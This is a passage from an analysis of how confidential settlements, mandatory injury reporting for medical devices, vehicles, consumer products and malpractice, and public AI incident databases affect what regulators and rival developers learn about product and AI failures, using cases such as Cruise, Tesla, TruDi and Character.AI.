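If the first case is public, the company expects to pay 5 × $10 million × 0.8 = $40 million without a redesign, so it spends $30 million on the redesign. If the case is secret, it expects to pay only 5 × $10 million × 0.3 = $15 million, so it leaves the product alone. Secrecy saves the company $15 million, and the first victim can bargain for a share. Even if she obtained all of it, the company would pay $15 million to her and $15 million to later victims, which equals the cost of the redesign, so it would still have no reason to prefer the redesign.

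The later victims suffer $50 million in harm and recover $15 million on average, leaving them $35 million worse off than if the company had redesigned the product. The company and the first victim together gain $15 million. The secret deal therefore causes a net loss of $20 million, the difference between the harm and the cost of preventing it.

Changing the cost of the redesign shows when secrecy matters.

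| Cost of redesign | If the first case is public | If it is secret | Most the company would pay for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million | Redesigns | Redesigns | Nothing |
| $30 million | Redesigns | Does not redesign | $15 million |
| $45 million | Does not redesign | Does not redesign | $25 million |

Secrecy makes this product more dangerous only if the redesign costs between $15 million and $40 million. If it costs $45 million, the company would not redesign the product even without secrecy, so secrecy causes no extra injuries and only reduces the compensation later victims receive. Yet silence is worth the most to the company in this case, so a large payment for silence is poor evidence that secrecy left a danger in place.

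The gap between 0.8 and 0.3 may also be too wide for many real cases, because the complaint usually stays public. If public complaints raised the lower probability to 0.65, the company would expect to pay $32.5 million and would redesign the product with or without secrecy. The example also leaves out regulators, lost sales and punitive damages, all of which could make hiding the defect less attractive.

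### Cheap patches and uninformed rivals

A software patch can cost far less than replacing a part such as General Motors' ignition switch in millions of cars. The company in the illustration would pay for a $2 million patch even if its settlements were secret.

The formula for replacing a technology leads to the same conclusion. Suppose each injury does $100,000 of harm and each claim costs the two sides $40,000 to settle, with the same probabilities of 0.8 and 0.3. L is then $132,000 with open settlements and $112,000 with secret ones. If a replacement costs $1,000 per user, a company with open settlements will tolerate 7.6 more injuries per 1,000 users than it expects from a new technology, and a company with secret settlements will tolerate 8.9 more. If a replacement costs $10 per user, the figures are 7.6 and 8.9 per 100,000 users. Secrecy therefore makes less difference to the company's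 own product when the replacement is cheaper.

Not every software repair is cheap, though. Code that restricts a driver-assistance system to suitable roads may cost little to write, but the restriction could make the car less attractive to buyers. A stricter self-harm filter may annoy chatbot users who are in no danger. A camera that cannot see through sun glare may need new hardware. These costs and drawbacks could be large enough for secrecy to affect whether the company makes the repair.

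Even when a repair is cheap, the company may keep quiet about the fault because an announcement could help earlier victims prove their claims and prompt others to sue. If it makes the repair quietly, its own product improves, but a rival with the same fault learns nothing. Suppose five of the rival's users will each suffer the same $10 million injury unless the rival also makes a $2 million patch. The rival would pay for the patch if it knew of the fault, but otherwise it may not learn of the danger until its own users start getting hurt.

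In this version, secrecy does harm without weakening anyone's incentive to be safe. The first company has repaired its product, but the second lacks information. The safety model cannot capture this harm because it contains only one company. Daughety and Reinganum (2004) also modelled two competing companies, each of which knows the quality of its own product, but they studied how the companies signal quality to buyers.

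For AI, the difference between what one company learns and what the whole industry learns probably matters more than the effect on incentives. Character.AI announced its restrictions on minors, so competitors could copy them, but a change inside a model or a safety filter may not be visible to the public. Outsiders might see a company's injury rate fall without learning what had worked.

The assumptions about buyers fit AI less well. Many people use chatbots free of charge, so they cannot learn much about safety from the price. The cyclist in the earlier example did not buy the car. When Daughety and Reinganum extend the safety model to include bystanders, they find that the company keeps technologies it should replace even when settlements are open. Openness would reduce that problem but not remove it, because buyers do not demand a discount for harm to strangers, and bystanders who cannot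 prove their claims bear the loss themselves.

### Do organisations learn from being sued?

Unlike the company in the safety model, real organisations often do not add up the complaints they receive to learn exactly how dangerous their products are. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, first noticed this as a civil rights lawyer in New York. While working on a class action against the Department of Corrections, she interviewed officers who had no idea how many times people had sued them, according to WKMS (2023).

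Schwartz later studied 26 law enforcement agencies and reported in *Myths and Mechanics of Deterrence* that officials rarely had much useful information about lawsuits alleging misconduct by their officers. Some departments systematically ignored this information. A city's lawyers might know a great deal about a case that the police chief had never examined.

*What Police Learn from Lawsuits* (Schwartz, 2012) describes a few departments that do better by collecting information at every stage of a case, comparing it with other records and having independent auditors review it. One department found a cluster of head-injury claims against officers on the night shift at a single station. It retrained those officers and supervised them more closely, and both the blows to the head and the lawsuits declined.

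Hospitals pay much more attention to lawsuits. For *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform*, Schwartz (2013) surveyed the more than 5,000 members of a national association, mostly hospital risk managers, received 413 replies, and conducted 35 interviews. More than 95% of those who answered the question found at least one kind of information from lawsuits useful for safety. Eighty-one percent said they often or sometimes reviewed material from discovery for lessons, and 58% said that more than a tenth of claims concerned alleged negligence they had not known about.

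Hospitals have incident reports and internal reviews, but these mostly catch mistakes that someone notices at the time. If a doctor misreads an X-ray as normal, nobody files a report, and the hospital may discover the error only when the patient develops advanced lung cancer years later and sues. Staff also don't always report the mistakes they know about. In one hospital that the researcher Lori Andrews studied, only about 13% of the patients who brought claims had an incident report on file.

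A chatbot company could have a similar blind spot. Its monitoring may flag a single alarming message but miss a user's dependence that grows over months, until the user's family complains and presents the conversations together.

These findings mostly concern what a defendant learns about itself, and a confidential settlement doesn't have to prevent that learning. A hospital that settles still has its own records and its lawyers' analysis. Secrecy may even help it learn. Some risk managers avoided discussing open cases in detail because a plaintiff's lawyer might obtain the discussion. One said her staff talked sooner and more openly after the hospital gained federal protection for its internal safety reviews.

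In 1983 the American Society of Anesthesiologists began a study of closed malpractice files, which could include medical records, expert reviews, summaries of testimony and the settlement sum. Researchers looked for patterns across many cases and told the profession what they found. About ten years later, the error rate had fallen to one in 200,000 uses of anaesthesia, from one in every 10,000 to 20,000. Schwartz reports that the study is widely considered the main cause. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the study's effect from that of other improvements in anaesthesia, but the project shows that researchers can learn from settled claims without making every file public.

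Schwartz (2015), in *Introspection Through Litigation*, argues that an organisation is likely to learn from lawsuits only if it has a reason to improve, considers lawsuits a useful source of information, and has the staff and systems to analyse them. AI developers have a financial reason to prevent claims and engineers who could do the analysis, but their lawyers might keep the evidence from those engineers. Schwartz cites a 1983 study of manufacturers by George Eads and Peter Reuter, who found that companies treated product lawsuits as "essentially a random influence". The two companies with the most lawsuits had taken steps to keep litigation from influencing their designs.

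If companies behave like that, making settlements public may do less for safety than the models predict. A design team that ignores lawsuits will not respond much to higher expected legal costs, although its managers might. Rivals could still benefit from the information if their own engineers read it.

### What remains unmeasured

Neither the models nor the surveys measure how secrecy affects injury rates. Schwartz's respondents described their own practices. Fewer than one in ten of the people who received the survey replied, and those who did may care more about safety than the rest. Schwartz says she cannot calculate "with any precision" how much lawsuits have contributed to improvements. Researchers who don't know which claims settled secretly can hardly compare what happened after those claims with what happened after others.

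Cases such as those of General Motors and Remington show how secrecy could allow further injuries, but people disagree about what would have happened without it. Luban, a legal scholar, listed products with alleged defects that secrecy had hidden, including silicone breast implants, pickup trucks, heart valves and a sleeping pill. Arthur Miller argued that sealed settlements had not caused the further harm in many such cases.

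To measure how secrecy affects injuries, researchers would do better to compare products than states with and without a sunshine law. A carmaker usually sells the same design across the country, so if Florida's sunshine law led it to repair a fault, drivers in Georgia would benefit too, and the two states' injury rates could look alike even if the law had prevented many deaths. Openness may also encourage more people to report injuries, which would make a product look more dangerous just as it became safer. It would therefore also be better to count injuries from records that do not depend on lawsuits, such as police crash reports. For chatbots, researchers would first need a reliable count of injuries.

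## What mandatory reporting has achieved for medical devices and vehicles

Makers of medical devices and cars must report many injuries to federal regulators whether or not anyone sues, and an NDA with the victim does not remove that duty. If such reporting works, a regulator should learn of a hazard even when every claim over it settles in secret. Five American schemes provide a test of this, and under two of them the settlement or payment itself triggers the report.

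| Scheme | What triggers a report | Deadline | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device reports | The company learns of a death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent | Each report, with redactions |
| Early-warning reports on vehicles | A claim over a death or injury, or a notice that blames a possible defect | Quarterly | Basic facts about each death or injury |
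| Automated-driving crash order | A serious crash with the system on | 5 days | Each report, with redactions |
| Three-lawsuit rule for consumer products | A third injury suit settled or lost in a two-year period | 30 days | Nothing |
| National Practitioner Data Bank | A malpractice payment on behalf of a doctor or other practitioner | 30 days | Data without names |

### What device makers must report

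FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* says a manufacturer must notify the FDA within 30 days of learning that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. The manufacturer must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. This rule covers some near misses, which NHTSA has declined to make carmakers report. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but they report serious injuries only to the manufacturer and need not report malfunctions. The FDA therefore depends on manufacturers for most of what it learns about device problems.

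Manufacturers must evaluate every complaint to decide whether it describes a reportable event. A complaint is any communication alleging that a device is faulty, including a letter from a victim's lawyer. If the company later settles with the victim, it still has to report the injury.

The reports go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The FDA receives more than two million a year, according to its *MDR Data Files*. It removes trade secrets and the names of patients, reporters and hospitals before publishing the reports. A report usually gives the device model, codes for what went wrong and a description of the event. Some include the manufacturer's evaluation, which is the part most likely to explain the cause. In March 2026 the FDA launched a system that publishes reports in real time, and planned to move MAUDE's reports into it by the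 end of May.

Filing a report is not an admission that the device caused the injury. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* also warns readers not to calculate injury rates from the reports or use them to compare devices. Many events go unreported, nobody verifies most of the reports, and the database doesn't record how often people use each device.

### Late reports and hidden reports

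Many manufacturers miss the deadline. BMJ Group's *Over 1.2 million medical device side-effect reports not submitted within legal timeframe* (2025) describes a study of 4.4 million manufacturer reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. About 600,000 were definitely late, or 16% of those with usable dates, and two-thirds of the late reports arrived after more than six months. The late reports covered 1,004 deaths. The headline figure also includes 685,094 reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time.

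Three manufacturers, Becton Dickinson, Medtronic and Dentsply, filed 54.8% of the late reports, according to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals. The researchers could not tell whether companies had withheld information or had needed time to check it. The FDA could still fix much of the problem by pursuing a few companies.

For two decades the FDA kept many reports out of public view. Under its Alternative Summary Reporting Program, which began in 1997, it let some manufacturers send quarterly summaries of well-known problems instead of individual reports. The FDA did not publish these summaries, which eventually contained more than six million records, because MAUDE could not accept their format. The programme excluded nearly all deaths, but it covered injuries and malfunctions that would have shown how often a device failed.

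Surgical staplers were the best-known example. In March 2019 Kaiser Health News reported that MAUDE contained 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while manufacturers had sent the FDA nearly 10,000 malfunction reports through the programme. Surgeons who searched the public database would have had little reason to worry. The FDA formally ended the programme that June and released the old records, and in 2021 it imposed stricter requirements on staplers. No settlement had kept those reports secret, but people who could have used them did not have them until the FDA released them.

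### Lawsuits and the da Vinci robot

Lawsuits and reports influenced each other in the case of Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci robot. A surgeon controls the robot's instruments from a console, and some of them use electricity to cut or seal tissue. The insulating cover on one instrument could crack and let current jump to the patient's organs.

Medtech Insight's *FDA Investigates Adverse Events Reported With Da Vinci Robot* says that adverse event reports about the surgical robot were increasing by early 2013 and that the FDA surveyed surgeons about it. That May, its manufacturer, Intuitive, warned hospitals about tiny cracks in the robot's electrified scissors. In July the FDA sent the company a warning letter. BLB&G's *Intuitive Surgical Inc. Derivative Litigation*, a page by a law firm that sued on behalf of shareholders, describes the letter as finding that Intuitive had under-reported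 hundreds or even thousands of these electrical faults. The firm had an interest in exaggerating the lapse, but Intuitive had also written to customers about the scissors' covers in 2011 without telling the FDA.

Patients' claims were accumulating at the same time, and outsiders could not see all of them. Intuitive had signed tolling agreements with plaintiffs' lawyers, which suspend the deadline for suing while the two sides negotiate. If such a claim settles, the patient never files a complaint that other victims could read. According to Claims Journal's *Intuitive Surgical Insurer Alleges Company Hid Legal Claims* (2013), even Intuitive's insurer said the company had told it about 25 claims but not about the tolling agreements. Mandatory reporting should be most valuable for claims like these, because the company must report the injury even if nobody sues.

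Court files also helped show which reports were missing. Marty Makary and other researchers at Johns Hopkins compared lawsuits and news stories about robotic surgery with the FDA's records. They found eight cases that companies had reported late, incorrectly or not at all. There may have been more, because the researchers could find only cases that someone had made public.

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) used software to read 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013, which included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. It found another 160 events in which the text described an injury but the reporter had chosen a different label, such as "malfunction". Only 40 of the reports came from published articles or legal disputes. The rate of all reported events rose to about 1,000 per 100,000 operations in 2013, but the rate of deaths and injuries stayed at about 83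 per 100,000. Intuitive had begun reporting more kinds of broken instrument in 2012, which probably explains some of the increase.

The same problem makes recent figures hard to interpret. An FDA listing for the da Vinci's class of device shows 1,997 reports in 2021 and 49,305 in 2025. The robots may have become less reliable, surgeons may have used them more, or manufacturers may have changed what they report. The most common entry is for material that had split, torn or been cut. An engineer can learn from this where to look, but not how many patients the damage harmed.

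### What the forms miss about AI

Device reporting developed around hardware such as hip implants and fits AI less well. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports to a set of 823 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had cleared since 2010. Two kinds of product, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. Their makers may have reported more diligently, so these products were not necessarily the most dangerous.

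Many reports lacked basic facts. None of the 943 gave the event's location, 32% had no date and 30% omitted the reporter's occupation. Reports on other devices nearly always lacked a location too, but only 22% had no date and 13% omitted the occupation. These facts matter for AI because a model may work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients.

The labels on reports could also be misleading. The reports listed two deaths, both among users of the glucose monitor, but the text did not link either death to the device. Another report recorded an injury after a heart-scan analysis had wrongly cleared a patient, and the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst. By contrast, a remote patient-monitoring system had only two reports, both labelled as malfunctions, but in each case it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people.

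Some of the most important failures would never produce a report. Suppose a device estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, but only 30 have it. A doctor who sees one healthy patient cannot detect the error, because one in five patients with an 80% chance should be healthy. The fault appears only when someone compares predictions with outcomes across the group. The same is true when accuracy declines because the patients have changed since the company trained the model. Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report quarterly on significant changes to the training data or the conditions of use.

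MAUDE also has no field for the software version, although a manufacturer may mention it in the description. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites a study in which 44.9% of the AI-enabled radiology devices examined had received version updates. When a report omits the version, other developers have the same problem as with redacted crash reports. The FDA also lets makers of many devices combine similar malfunctions into one quarterly summary. Unlike the old summaries, these are public, but they contain less detail about each event.

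Even finding the reports is difficult. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes searches that were "highly burdensome", partly because regulators' names for device types do not show which devices use AI. In an investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), Reuters matched MAUDE with the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices and found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025. At least 115 of them mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming.

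The same investigation describes malfunctions and injuries that neither the reports nor the lawsuits have explained. TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Its maker, Acclarent, added AI in 2021. In roughly the three years before that, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, in which at least ten people were injured. Surgeons may have used TruDi more after the AI was added, and the reports don't establish whether the AI was responsible. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, says the reports prove only that a TruDi was in use when something went wrong.

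Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough had strokes after operations with TruDi and sued Acclarent in Texas. Fernihough alleges that the company accepted 80% accuracy as its goal for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Protective orders kept Reuters from seeing the surgeon's records in Ralph's case and the material supporting Fernihough's claims. Other makers of surgical navigation systems can therefore read that TruDi may have misled surgeons, but they cannot find out what might have caused it to do so.

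Reports do not seem to have prompted most recalls of AI-enabled devices either. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices and matched only 14 of the 43 that companies had recalled to reports in MAUDE. For 22, it found nothing in MAUDE or in the safety notices of 18 European countries. The search used device and manufacturer names, so it may have missed some reports. But manufacturers can also find faults through their own testing and use a recall to repair a device that nobody had reported.

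### Firestone and early warning

Congress required carmakers to report more after treads peeled off Firestone tyres, often on Ford Explorers, which then rolled over. Firestone recalled millions of tyres in August 2000, and NHTSA eventually linked the failures to 271 deaths. Victims had been suing for years, and many had settled confidentially. In 1998, a researcher at the insurer State Farm told NHTSA of 21 failures, but the agency did not open an investigation until 2000.

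Some plaintiffs' lawyers had also kept quiet. The New York Times reported in 2001 that a group of lawyers and a safety consultant had noticed the pattern in 1996 but did not tell NHTSA for four years. They feared that the agency would investigate, find no defect and so weaken their cases. The Meltons' lawyer had the same worry about General Motors' ignition switch. In both cases, the lawyers' reason for silence did not depend on an NDA, so a sunshine law alone would not have removed it.

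The TREAD Act, which Congress passed in late 2000, puts the duty on the manufacturer instead. Every quarter, larger carmakers must list each death or injury for which they have received a claim, with the vehicle, the date and the parts the claimant blames. They must also report how many complaints, warranty claims and field reports they have received. NHTSA's definition of a claim includes a settlement that the victim signs without first making a written demand, so the carmaker in the earlier example would have to list the cyclist's death even if it had paid his widow to stay silent before she hired a lawyer.

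NHTSA publishes the entries for deaths and injuries but keeps warranty claims, complaints and field reports confidential. An entry may list the forward collision avoidance system as at fault without describing what the system did wrong. NHTSA has to ask the company for that, and the company may not answer candidly. When the agency asked General Motors about a 2004 crash that killed Gene Erickson in a Saturn Ion, the company replied that it had not assessed the cause. One of its engineers had already concluded that the car had probably lost power, The New York Times reported in 2014.

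Some companies did not even list the claims. In 2014 Honda admitted that it had failed to report 1,729 deaths and injuries over 11 years, which it blamed on coding errors and on reading the rule too narrowly. Eight of them involved ruptured Takata airbags. Honda paid $70 million in penalties, and Fiat Chrysler agreed to pay the same amount in 2015 for its own reporting failures. That year, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA did not verify whether manufacturers' early-warning data were complete and accurate. If Honda had reported the eight airbag cases, NHTSA might have recognised the Takata pattern sooner, regardless of any confidentiality terms in the victims' settlements.

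### The order on automated-driving crashes

Early-warning reports arrive quarterly and depend on someone making a claim. Since June 2021, NHTSA's standing order has required companies to report individual crashes much faster. The order applies to driver-assistance systems and to fully automated vehicles, such as Waymo's robotaxis, and would cover the cyclist's death in the earlier example.

NHTSA's third amendment, which took effect in June 2025, extended the deadline for reporting the most serious crashes from one day to five. This deadline now applies if a crash kills someone, sends someone to hospital, involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or sets off an airbag. Companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash just because the car was towed away, though they still must for a fully automated vehicle. They also report less serious crashes of automated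 vehicles monthly, but now only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. These changes reduce paperwork, but they also exclude minor crashes that could have given early warning of a fault.

Published totals reflect how companies collect data as much as they reflect safety. The first release, in June 2022, listed 392 driver-assistance crashes over about ten months, of which 273 involved Teslas. Tesla had many cars with driver assistance on the road, and they can report crashes automatically, whereas some competitors rely mostly on customer complaints. Tesla still misses crashes, because it mainly receives data when a crash sets off an airbag or similar device, as NHTSA noted in 2024, and airbags inflate in only about 18% of police-reported crashes. In August 2025 the agency began an inquiry into why Tesla had submitted some reports months late. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection,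 which it said it had fixed.

The reports have nevertheless led to investigations. Four crashes reported under the order, including the one that killed Johna Story, prompted NHTSA to examine Full Self-Driving in poor visibility. In October 2025 the agency opened another investigation into Teslas that broke traffic laws, citing six reports of cars that drove through a red light and crashed. Several incidents had happened at the same intersection in Maryland, where Tesla had already made a change to address the problem. Developers of other systems that read traffic lights could test them for a similar fault, although Tesla redacted its descriptions of the crashes.

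A recall can reveal more, because a manufacturer that decides a vehicle has a safety defect must send NHTSA a report describing it within five working days, and the agency publishes that report along with the remedy. On December 11, 2023, two Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck minutes apart. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and Waymo's software wrongly predicted where it would go. Nobody was hurt. Waymo updated its cars within about a month and recalled the old software in February 2024. Other developers learned what the situation was, what type of error occurred and that Waymo had fixed it, even though the crashes would probably never have led to a lawsuit.

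Continued reporting can also show whether a repair works. In December 2023, Tesla recalled more than two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on drivers, after a long investigation. By the following April, NHTSA had learned of 20 crashes involving cars with the new software, and it began investigating whether the remedy was adequate. A lawsuit over one earlier crash could not have shown whether the remedy worked, because it would have concerned the old software.

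### What Cruise left out

This kind of reporting relies on companies to describe their own failures honestly. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the collision to NHTSA but left out the dragging, which was the part other developers most needed to know about. Few human drivers would have driven on with a person underneath the car, though many could have failed to avoid her when she was thrown in front of them.

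Investigators hired by Cruise later concluded that its staff had meant to rely on a video of the crash to inform officials at their meetings, but a poor internet connection had sometimes interrupted it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which said it learned of the dragging from another government agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November, explaining that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed still.

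Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million in September 2024. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report and agreed to pay another $500,000. Those sums were small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing its permits probably hurt Cruise much more. The company also settled with the woman, reportedly for at least $8 million. The settlement hid little about the cause, because the recall report had already described the fault. But the public learned of the fault only because officials had a video to compare with Cruise's account. Chatbot developers have no equivalent duty to show regulators their logs.

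### Reports that a settlement triggers

In 1990, Congress required manufacturers of consumer products to report some lawsuit settlements. A manufacturer must notify the Consumer Product Safety Commission if three lawsuits over deaths or grievous injuries from the same model end in a settlement or a judgment for the plaintiff within a two-year period. The report is due within 30 days of the third settlement or judgment. Grievous injuries include amputations, severe burns and injuries that require a long hospital stay. The law makes no exception for confidential settlements. The company may deny in its report that the product was at fault.

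The rule has large gaps. The two-year periods are fixed, and the current one ends on December 31, 2026, so a company that settles two suits that December and a third in January has no duty to report under this rule. Claims that settle before anyone sues do not count, which gives a company a reason to pay early. The manufacturer need only report the model, the type of injury and how each suit ended, not the cause. A separate rule requires a company to report within 24 hours once it has evidence of a defect that could create a substantial hazard, but the company has to judge for itself whether the evidence is strong enough, which leaves more room for argument than counting settlements does.

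Congress also barred the commission from publishing what companies submit under the three-lawsuit rule. The rule is a compromise that informs the regulator of the pattern but leaves competitors and later victims unaware of it. Outsiders also cannot check how many companies comply or whether the reports have led to recalls.

Malpractice payments have their own reporting system, the National Practitioner Data Bank, which opened in 1990. Anyone who pays to settle a written malpractice claim on behalf of a doctor or other practitioner must report the payment within 30 days, however small it is. The report names the practitioner and describes what allegedly went wrong. Hospitals must check the data bank before letting a doctor practise there and every two years afterwards. State licensing boards can also consult it, but patients cannot. Researchers can use a version without names.

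A hospital can keep a doctor out of the data bank by paying the claim itself and having the patient drop the doctor from it, since a payment for an organisation alone need not be reported. Some payers also ignored the reporting rule. In 2005 federal inspectors found that agencies of the health department, which runs the data bank, had failed to report as many as 474 malpractice cases.

The data bank offers rare evidence on whether people settle less when they have to report settlements. In a 2003 study of malpractice insurers' claims, Waters and colleagues concluded that doctors and insurers had become less likely to settle after the data bank opened, especially for payments below $50,000. Other changes in malpractice litigation may have contributed, but a doctor has good reason to fight a small claim if paying it creates a permanent record under his or her name. The three-lawsuit rule creates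 less of this pressure because a single settlement doesn't trigger a report, and the reports are about a product rather than a person.

### Patients who may not complain

A payer's report to the data bank contains only the payer's version of events. The patient might give their own account by complaining to a regulator, but some settlements forbid this. *Non-Disclosure Provisions in Medical Malpractice Settlements* (Morris, 2023) describes a study by Sage, Jablonski and Thomas of claims against the University of Texas health system. Of 124 settlements, 110 contained an NDA. All 110 kept the settlement amount secret, nearly half prohibited disclosure of the facts of the claim, and more than a quarter barred patients from reporting to regulators. The most common wording that Morris quotes ruled out "even an anonymous complaint" to the Texas Medical Board.

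These settlements come from one hospital system in one state and date from 2012 or earlier. Even so, it is hard to see a legitimate purpose for such a clause, since a hospital can protect a patient's privacy and keep the sum secret without stopping a willing patient from contacting the board that licenses doctors. California prohibits doctors from putting such terms in their settlements.

An institution may not act even when it has information about a doctor. Yvon Baribeau, a heart surgeon in New Hampshire, settled 21 malpractice claims, 14 of them over deaths, according to a 2022 Boston Globe investigation that Morris recounts. Many of the families had signed NDAs, and the state medical board's website showed a clean record. Morris puts much of the blame on the NDAs, which did keep the families from warning other patients and made the Globe's reporting harder. But medical staff at the hospital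 knew about the problems, and a former colleague had filed a whistle-blower suit. The hospital continued to praise Baribeau even after he retired in 2019.

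## What public AI incident databases can and cannot recover

The public learned of Baribeau's settlements from a newspaper, and most of what outsiders know about AI failures also comes from the press. Four projects collect this material for people who build, buy or regulate AI systems. They work from published sources, so they don't need any company's consent, and a settlement does not remove an entry. But they cannot obtain anything that a company or a protective order has kept out of those sources.

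### Four collections

The AI Incident Database opened to the public in November 2020. Its founder argued in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) that AI companies "repeatedly make the same mistakes" because they have no shared memory of past failures. He modelled the database on aviation's accident records and on a public register that numbers software vulnerabilities so that everyone can refer to them the same way. The database also numbers its incidents, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes are listed as incident 3.

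Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or official report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and harm or near harm that probably would not have happened in much the same way without that system. A danger that has not yet hurt anyone is an "issue" instead. If the same system fails again for similar reasons and with similar results, editors can file the new event as a "variant" of the first.

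These categories can be difficult to apply. When *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed them, the database had received at least nine reports about Israeli facial recognition at Palestinian checkpoints. The editors had not accepted any as an incident because they were waiting for a known misidentification. Once one occurred, every further mistake might have needed its own entry, which would soon have overwhelmed a small team.

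The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, automates this work. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. OpenAI's language models then identify the events that involve harm from AI, summarise each one, and check whether the monitor already contains it.

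The AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository also takes submissions from the public. Its definition of an incident, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers only an event that "becomes public", so an injury that a company settles before the public hears of it does not count. The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds labels to entries from the AI Incident Database. One set of labels records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release. Another sorts the harm into seven domains and 24 subdomains.

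| Collection | Who selects the entries | What counts | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Human editors | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played a part | 962 incidents in March 2025 |
| OECD monitor | Language models | Harm (an "incident") or a plausible risk of it (a "hazard") | Grows by about 10 or 30 a day (the OECD gives both figures) |
| AIAAIC repository | Human editors | A public event that causes or could cause harm | Hundreds of incidents in 2025 |
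| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database's editors | The same as for that database | Depends on that database |

The AI Incident Database held just over 300 incidents in 2022. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 750 two years later, and by March 2025 the database held 962, drawn from 4,743 reports. An article from January 2026 is numbered 6782, so the collection has probably grown a good deal since.

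### From a lawsuit to an entry

Atherton and McGregor prefer to base a new entry on a primary document, such as a regulator's notice, a recall report or a court filing. Few recall reports or regulators' notices exist for chatbots, so lawsuits are especially important. Sewell Setzer III died in February 2024, and his mother sued Character.AI nearly eight months later. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 826* contains 38 reports on his death. The first is her complaint, and most of the others are news stories about the lawsuit. If Character.AI had paid her before she sued, the database might have had no entry on his death.

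A car crash is harder to keep secret. Reporters covered Walter Huang's crash within about a week, a year before his family sued Tesla.

Editors of the AI Incident Database add a lawsuit over a known failure to the existing entry rather than creating a new incident, and they treat a settlement as one kind of response to the incident. If the defendant admits nothing, Atherton and McGregor tell editors to keep describing the wrongdoing as alleged. This is fair to the company, but an allegation may then stay in the database indefinitely without anyone confirming or refuting it. The editors added a dated note about the settlement to Setzer's entry and attached The New York Times' *Google and Character.AI to Settle Lawsuit Over Teenager’s Death* (2026). Readers can see how the case ended but not why the chatbot replied as it did.

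A settlement can also prompt the OECD's software to create an entry. News of Tesla's September 2026 agreement with the Mendoza family led to an entry, labelled as an incident, about a crash more than three years earlier. The entry mentions the confidential settlement and the claims about Tesla's marketing, but does not include the software version, logs or details of any repair.

### Two settled cases, checked

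The table checks what another developer could learn from Setzer's entry and from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 321*, which covers Huang's crash.

| What a developer needs | Huang's Tesla | Setzer's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The car model and the Autopilot functions in use, but no software version | Only the product name, "Character.ai" |
| Conditions | The time, place and speed, and a faded lane line | Months of conversations with a *Game of Thrones* character |
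| Logs | Investigators' account of the car's data | Excerpts from the conversations |
| Cause | The NTSB's findings | His mother's allegations |
| Fix | None identified | Safety features the company announced, without results |

Huang's entry is better mainly because the NTSB investigated his crash. Axios' *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot crash lawsuit* (2024) also relied on that investigation for the probable cause. The court filings revealed none of the settlement's details.

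In a Washington Post article archived in the AI Incident Database, Tesla's lawyers describe the lane line that confused Autopilot as "faded and nearly obliterated". Another carmaker could use this detail to test its own software on worn lane markings. The detail reached the press because the lawsuit had produced public court documents before it settled.

A developer can learn much less from the MIT labels than from the underlying reports. Software classified Huang's crash as "lack of capability or robustness", with AI as the main cause. The NTSB had also faulted Tesla's monitoring of drivers, but an engineer who searched the labels for that kind of failure could miss this crash. Setzer's death is classified as "overreliance and unsafe use", again with AI as the main cause, although his mother and the company never resolved what part the chatbot had played.

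### One death, several entries

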